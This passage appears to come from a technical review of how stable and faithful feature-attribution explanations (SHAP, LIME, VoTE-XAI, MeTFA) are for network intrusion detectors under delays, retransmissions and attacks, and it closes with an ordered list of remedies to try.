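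At an attack size of 10%, the network misclassified 51.5% of the repaired records that it had originally classified correctly, so each average in that column combines records that kept their predicted class with records whose predicted class changed. The audit may avoid this mixing in a secondary measure, the "class-equivalent" overlap of top features, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues report for protocol-aware DeepLIFT as 0.87 at an attack size of 1% and 0.61 at 10%. If "class-equivalent" means that both records in a pair had the same predicted class, these figures are closer to a stability test, although the attack still determined the direction of the change.

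LIME's results show why a test needs to measure the explainer's noise. Its similarity scores were lowest under the smallest attack and rose as the attacks grew, so the attack was probably not the main cause of the low scores. Standard LIME already gave quite different results from run to run on two of the four datasets, and the audit doesn't subtract that noise from the comparison.

Attack results can still help in judging robustness to benign variation, but mainly when the explanations stay stable under attack. If a detector's explanations stay the same under changes an attacker has chosen, random changes of the same size will probably affect them little. Explanations that change under attack could still be stable under benign variation, because ordinary delays may almost never produce the one harmful change that an attacker needs.

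### What each design can show

In the table below, the last row describes a test that none of these studies carried out.

| What changes between the two explanations | Studies | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Warnecke and colleagues; El-Mahmoud and colleagues | How much of a difference the explainer's own randomness can cause | Whether any change in the traffic alters the explanation |
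| The records with which the explainer queries the model | El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Whether a result depends on how the explainer samples or chooses its reference | How often invalid queries occur, and whether they or the new sampling caused the difference |
| Slight noise in the flow record, with the same class and similar confidence | Tolay | How sensitive an explanation is close to a given record | How it responds to delays and retransmissions, which change features together |
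| Nearby alerts with the same predicted class | Kalakoti and colleagues | The largest change in an explanation within a small neighbourhood | Whether ordinary variation could turn one alert into the other |
| An attack on the classifier | Munilla and Khammas; El-Mahmoud and colleagues | How explanations behave when someone tries to mislead the model | How often ordinary traffic changes an explanation |
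| Delayed or retransmitted packets, with the flow record recomputed and the same correct class | None of the above | How often benign variation changes what an analyst sees | Whether the explanation was faithful in the first place |

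## Making explanations steadier without making them wrong

An explainer that returns the same ranking for every record passes every stability test but gives analysts no information. Poor feature selection can also make rankings more consistent by accident. Dietz and colleagues picked ten features at random from artificial datasets with many useful features. The SHAP and LIME rankings of the top features then matched more closely than after any of six proper selection methods, although the classifier had become much less accurate. Dietz and colleagues suspect that the random choice often left one strong feature among weak ones, so both explainers ranked it first.

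Treating every change in an explanation as a fault is the opposite mistake. In the two-tree ensemble, the delay reversed the signs of both attributions because it sent the input down a different branch in each tree. An explainer that hid the reversal would have described the model incorrectly. Before trying to steady an explanation, a tester therefore has to find out whether the model's behaviour changed or only the explanation did.

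### Pairing stability with faithfulness

Suppose Rate ranks first in the original record and IAT ranks first after a delay. The tester replaces Rate with a reference value, such as its median in benign traffic, in both records and notes how far each score falls. Then the tester does the same with IAT. These are three possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

| Fall in score from replacing Rate (before / after delay) | Fall in score from replacing IAT (before / after delay) | Interpretation |
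|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.50 | The model's reliance moved, so the new ranking is right |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.10 | The model's reliance stayed the same, so the new ranking is wrong |
| 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | The features are tied, so their order means little |

The first row also shows that the constant explainer can be wrong, because it would still rank Rate first after the delay even though replacing Rate now has little effect.

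For longer lists of features, *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses two standard tests. Deletion removes features from the input in order of importance, and a good ranking makes the score fall quickly. Insertion adds them to a blank input in the same order, and a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. The paper also computes "robust" versions of these tests, which apply one input's explanation to noisy copies of that input. With network traffic, a tester could use the original record's ranking to choose which features to replace in the delayed record. If this lowers the score as much as the delayed record's own ranking does, the two rankings identify the features the model relies on about equally well, and the difference between them matters little.

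Replacement tests can mislead, especially when features are redundant. Suppose a detector adds 0.5 to the score if Rate is above 100 packets per second or IAT is below 10 milliseconds. For a flow that meets both conditions, replacing either feature alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, but replacing both lowers the score by 0.5. Subasi and colleagues describe the same problem with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time. The shuffled feature's information is still available to the model through any strongly correlated feature. The tester should therefore replace related features together as well as separately.

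Replacing feature values can also create a record that no network could produce, which complicated the faithfulness scores in the protocol-aware audit. Copying a whole group of related values from a real benign flow reduces this problem. An explainer that fills in unknown features with averages has an advantage in a test that also replaces features with averages, so repeating the test with a second set of reference values is a useful check.

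Finally, two faithfulness tests can disagree. In one of Gan and colleagues' comparisons, their method improved an explainer's insertion score from 0.336 to 0.388 but worsened its deletion score from 0.100 to 0.111. The tester should choose the deciding measure before seeing the results.

Measuring both properties together is practical for traffic classifiers. *Improving IoT Security With Explainable AI* did so for SHAP and LIME on botnet detectors, using sensitivity to measure stability.

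### Grouping related features

Grouping combines the attributions of features that carry similar information. In the example flow, Rate and IAT swapped places after a delay. Adding up the attributions within two groups removes the swap:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Timing (Rate, IAT) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Size (Total size, Std, Min, Max) | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The normalised L1 change falls from 0.105 to 0.012. This steadies only the display, since the model and the explainer are unchanged. It takes almost no extra computation because the attributions already exist.

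The explainer can also treat each group as a single feature from the start. *ShaTS* (2025) computes Shapley values this way for models that detect anomalies in industrial devices over a time window. Its groups can be all measurements at one instant, one feature across the whole window, or several related features across the window. The second kind would suit a model that takes packet sequences as input, because a retransmission moves every later packet one place along, but "packet size across the flow" remains the same group. Grouping first also reduces the computation, since eight groups have only 256 subsets. The results can differ from those of summing individual features' values afterwards, because the two methods divide the credit for interactions between features differently.

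Wider groups are more stable but less informative. A single group containing every feature would always rank first, and its attribution would be the score minus the base value, making it another constant explainer. Attributions with opposite signs can also cancel within a group. In the two-tree ensemble, a timing group would have zero attribution both before and after the delay, which would hide the thresholds from an engineer. Showing the individual attributions on request avoids this.

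The tester should choose the feature groups before the test, because once the results are in, it is easy to find groups that hide the changes. *An Investigation of Feature-Grouping for Robust SHAP Explanations in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2025) examines grouping for intrusion detectors. The numbers in the table are invented, so an operator still has to measure the benefit of grouping on delayed and retransmitted traffic.

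### Selecting features before training

If credit moves between Rate and IAT because they are redundant, an engineer can remove one and retrain, which changes the model itself.

Dietz and colleagues tested six selection methods by measuring agreement between SHAP and LIME on the same record, which is only indirect evidence about stability. Two explainers can agree on a record and both change their rankings after a delay, or disagree while each stays stable.

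On CICIDS2017, most of the methods slightly increased agreement for a neural network, but the one with the largest increase also reduced F1 by about 5%. On Edge-IIoTset, a random forest already produced nearly perfect agreement on the top five features without any selection. Part of any increase may also be due to chance, because random top-five lists overlap far more when they are drawn from only ten features.

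Grouping features by correlation and keeping one from each group can also fail. On artificial data with many useless features, this method did worse than the others, probably because it kept some of the noise. Subasi and colleagues found that removing strongly correlated features before training can also produce top features that are inconsistent with those of the full model. Both rankings may be correct, since the smaller model may rely on different features, but an analyst who has learned to expect the old ones will have to learn the new ones.

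Removing a redundant feature can even make the classification less stable. In the two-tree ensemble, the score stayed the same only because the second tree offset the first. Without the second tree, the same delay would lower the score from 0.4 to 0.1. After feature selection, the tester should check both how many altered flows the model still classifies correctly and how stable their explanations are.

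### Changing how LIME samples and fits

LIME usually draws its altered copies from a normal distribution, which is symmetric, whereas many flow statistics have a cluster of small values and a few very large ones. Its surrogate, the simple model it fits to the copies, is usually linear. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene compared five distributions and three surrogates (a linear model, a decision tree and a random forest) on four classifiers of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic.

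They ran each version of LIME 30 times on the same record, with 5,000 altered copies per run, and compared the top ten features. Sampling from Pareto and Beta distributions generally gave the most repeatable lists. With a decision tree as the surrogate, the Jaccard overlap was 0.99 for a nearest-neighbour classifier under Pareto sampling and 0.71 for a decision-tree classifier under normal sampling.

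The choice of surrogate mattered more for fit. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For XGBoost with normal sampling, R² was 0.047 with the linear surrogate and close to 1 with the decision tree. A linear surrogate that reproduces less than 5% of the variation is a poor basis for an explanation, even if the explanation is repeatable.

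The tree's near-perfect R² may overstate how well it approximates the model, because R² is typically computed on the same altered copies that the surrogate was fitted to, and a deep tree can memorise 5,000 copies. Computing R² on newly generated copies would be a fairer test. The results also come from only three records, one from each of three traffic classes.

A tree surrogate is also harder to read than a linear one. A linear surrogate gives each feature a signed coefficient, but the usual importance values of a tree have no sign, so an analyst can't tell from them whether a feature pushed the score towards "attack" or away from it. Choosing a better distribution for each feature also doesn't preserve the relations between features, so an altered copy can still have a minimum gap larger than its mean gap.

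Other LIME variants change the sampling itself. According to Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene's review of earlier work, DLIME replaces random copies with the nearest cluster of training records, which makes the result repeatable but can reduce the local fit. S-LIME adds copies until the explanation stabilizes, but this takes more computation. CA-LIME generates copies that preserve causal relations between features, so it comes closest of these to suiting flow records.

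All of these changes modify the explainer. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene measured repeatability on unaltered records, so their results don't show what happens after a delay. A tree surrogate could add instability, because its splits can change abruptly between two similar records.

### Averaging over altered copies

Another way to steady an explainer is to average over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. Gan and colleagues' method, MeTFA, estimates the median instead and adds a significance test. It dates from 2022 and the experiments used image and text models that are now old, but the procedure doesn't depend on the type of model:

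1. Make N altered copies of the input (10 by default) and explain each one.
2. For each feature, sort the N attributions and compute a confidence interval for the median.
3. Average only the attributions inside that interval, which discards extreme values.

The test works because a random value has a 50% chance of exceeding the median. If a feature's median attribution is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least nine of ten attributions exceed that threshold is at most about 1%. A tester could compare two features the same way. If Rate ranks above IAT in nine of ten simulated delays, its lead is probably real. If it ranks higher in only six, the evidence is weak, because Rate would rank higher in at least six 38% of the time even if the features were tied, so a dashboard should show them as tied.

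On an image classifier, MeTFA cut the spread of the attributions from 0.116 to about 0.050. Any kind of averaging would probably achieve most of that reduction, since MeTFA's spread was only 5–6% smaller than SmoothGrad's when Gan and colleagues compared the two using ten copies.

Faithfulness changed in both directions. The table shows insertion minus deletion, for which higher is better, on clean images and on noisy copies:

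| Explainer | Clean, original | Clean, with MeTFA | Noisy, original | Noisy, with MeTFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.539 | 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.281 |

Smoothing made ScoreCAM and RISE explanations slightly worse for the exact image but much better for its neighbours. This tradeoff suits an analyst who wants an explanation that holds for both a flow and slightly delayed versions of it. It is less suitable for an engineer, because averaging over small delays could give both features in the two-tree ensemble attributions near zero, even though the model has a sharp threshold in each.

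Gan and colleagues randomly changed pixels in images and replaced words in text with synonyms. These changes resemble ordinary variation in photographs and language, but they do not represent network delays. For traffic, each copy should be made by altering the packets and recomputing the flow record, and the stability test should use delays left out of the averaging.

Computing time grows in proportion to N. At the speeds Tolay measured, averaging ten copies for each of 5,000 records would take about 15 seconds with his XGBoost model and almost two hours with his random forest.

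### Logic-based explanations

VoTE-XAI replaces attributions with a set of feature values that guarantees the classification, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal, so removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. To find the set, the program starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the remaining values no longer guarantee the same class.

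Suppose a detector reports an attack if the rate is above 100 packets per second or the mean gap is below 10 milliseconds. For a flow with 120 packets per second and a mean gap of 8.3 milliseconds, the rate alone and the gap alone are each a minimal explanation. A delay that lowers the rate to 119 leaves both explanations intact, because the rate and the gap still meet their thresholds.

If a delay changes only features outside the minimal set, the same set is still a correct and minimal explanation of the new record, because correctness and minimality depend only on the values inside the set. The program might still return a different minimal set, since the result of its deletions can depend on the other values. Checking the old set first would avoid that change.

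In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) compared VoTE-XAI with TreeSHAP on XGBoost models for three datasets of attacks on 5G networks. They explained 268 attacks that the models detected correctly.

| Dataset | Features available | Features per SHAP explanation | Features per VoTE-XAI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
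| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The comparison favours VoTE-XAI because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every feature with a positive SHAP attribution, however small, whereas a dashboard would normally show only the few with the largest attributions.

They also found VoTE-XAI more stable, but they defined stability as similarity between explanations of different alerts from the same type of attack. Explanations of two floods can differ for good reasons, so this does not test whether the explanation of a single flow changes when the flow is delayed. They also used a different measure for each method: how much a feature's attribution varied for SHAP, and how often a feature appeared for VoTE-XAI. During SYN floods, the SHAP attribution of mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28, which they counted as instability. But the attribution was always positive, so by the measure used for VoTE-XAI,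 the feature would have appeared in every SHAP explanation.

The frequencies for VoTE-XAI also cover all the minimal explanations of each alert, whereas an analyst would probably see only one. VoTE-XAI produced a single explanation in about 0.002 seconds or less, compared with about 0.03 seconds for SHAP. Finding all the minimal explanations took up to 9 seconds per alert on 5G-NIDD and an average of about 17 hours per attack type on the 478-feature dataset.

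Explanations can also be stable and faithful when the detector itself is bad. In 5G-NIDD, a flow sequence number called Seq appeared in every minimal explanation for seven of the eight attack types. If that number reflects the order in which the flows were recorded, the detector may have learned when the attacks took place.

VoTE-XAI is a different explainer that answers a different question. It shows an analyst which values were sufficient, but not how much each one contributed. Its guarantee also covers combinations of values that cannot occur, so a set may include features that are unnecessary for real traffic. An operator could test it under benign variation by delaying recorded packets and counting how often the old minimal set remains valid.

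### Which remedy to try first

It makes sense to start with remedies that are cheap and leave the detector alone:

1. Remove avoidable sampling noise. For a tree ensemble, this usually means using TreeSHAP instead of LIME. If LIME is necessary, increase the number of copies first, then try another distribution or surrogate and check the fit on new copies.
2. Group related features and display near-ties as ties. This is often enough for alert triage, where Rate and IAT lead to the same investigation.
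3. Average over simulated delays and retransmissions if harmful changes remain and the extra computing time is acceptable.
4. Try minimal explanations if the detector is a tree ensemble and analysts need a short list of sufficient reasons more than they need the size of each contribution.
5. Change the model last, because a new model needs a new test of its detection rate and false alarms. The options include fewer features, a random forest instead of XGBoost, smoother neural networks and, for attention, a replacement such as SEAT.

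After each step, the tester should repeat the stability test and the replacement tests on the same altered flows. If stability improves but replacing the top-ranked features now affects the score less, the remedy has probably made the explanation worse. If no remedy passes both tests, the safest choice is to show analysts the classification without a ranking and keep the ranking out of any program that blocks traffic.
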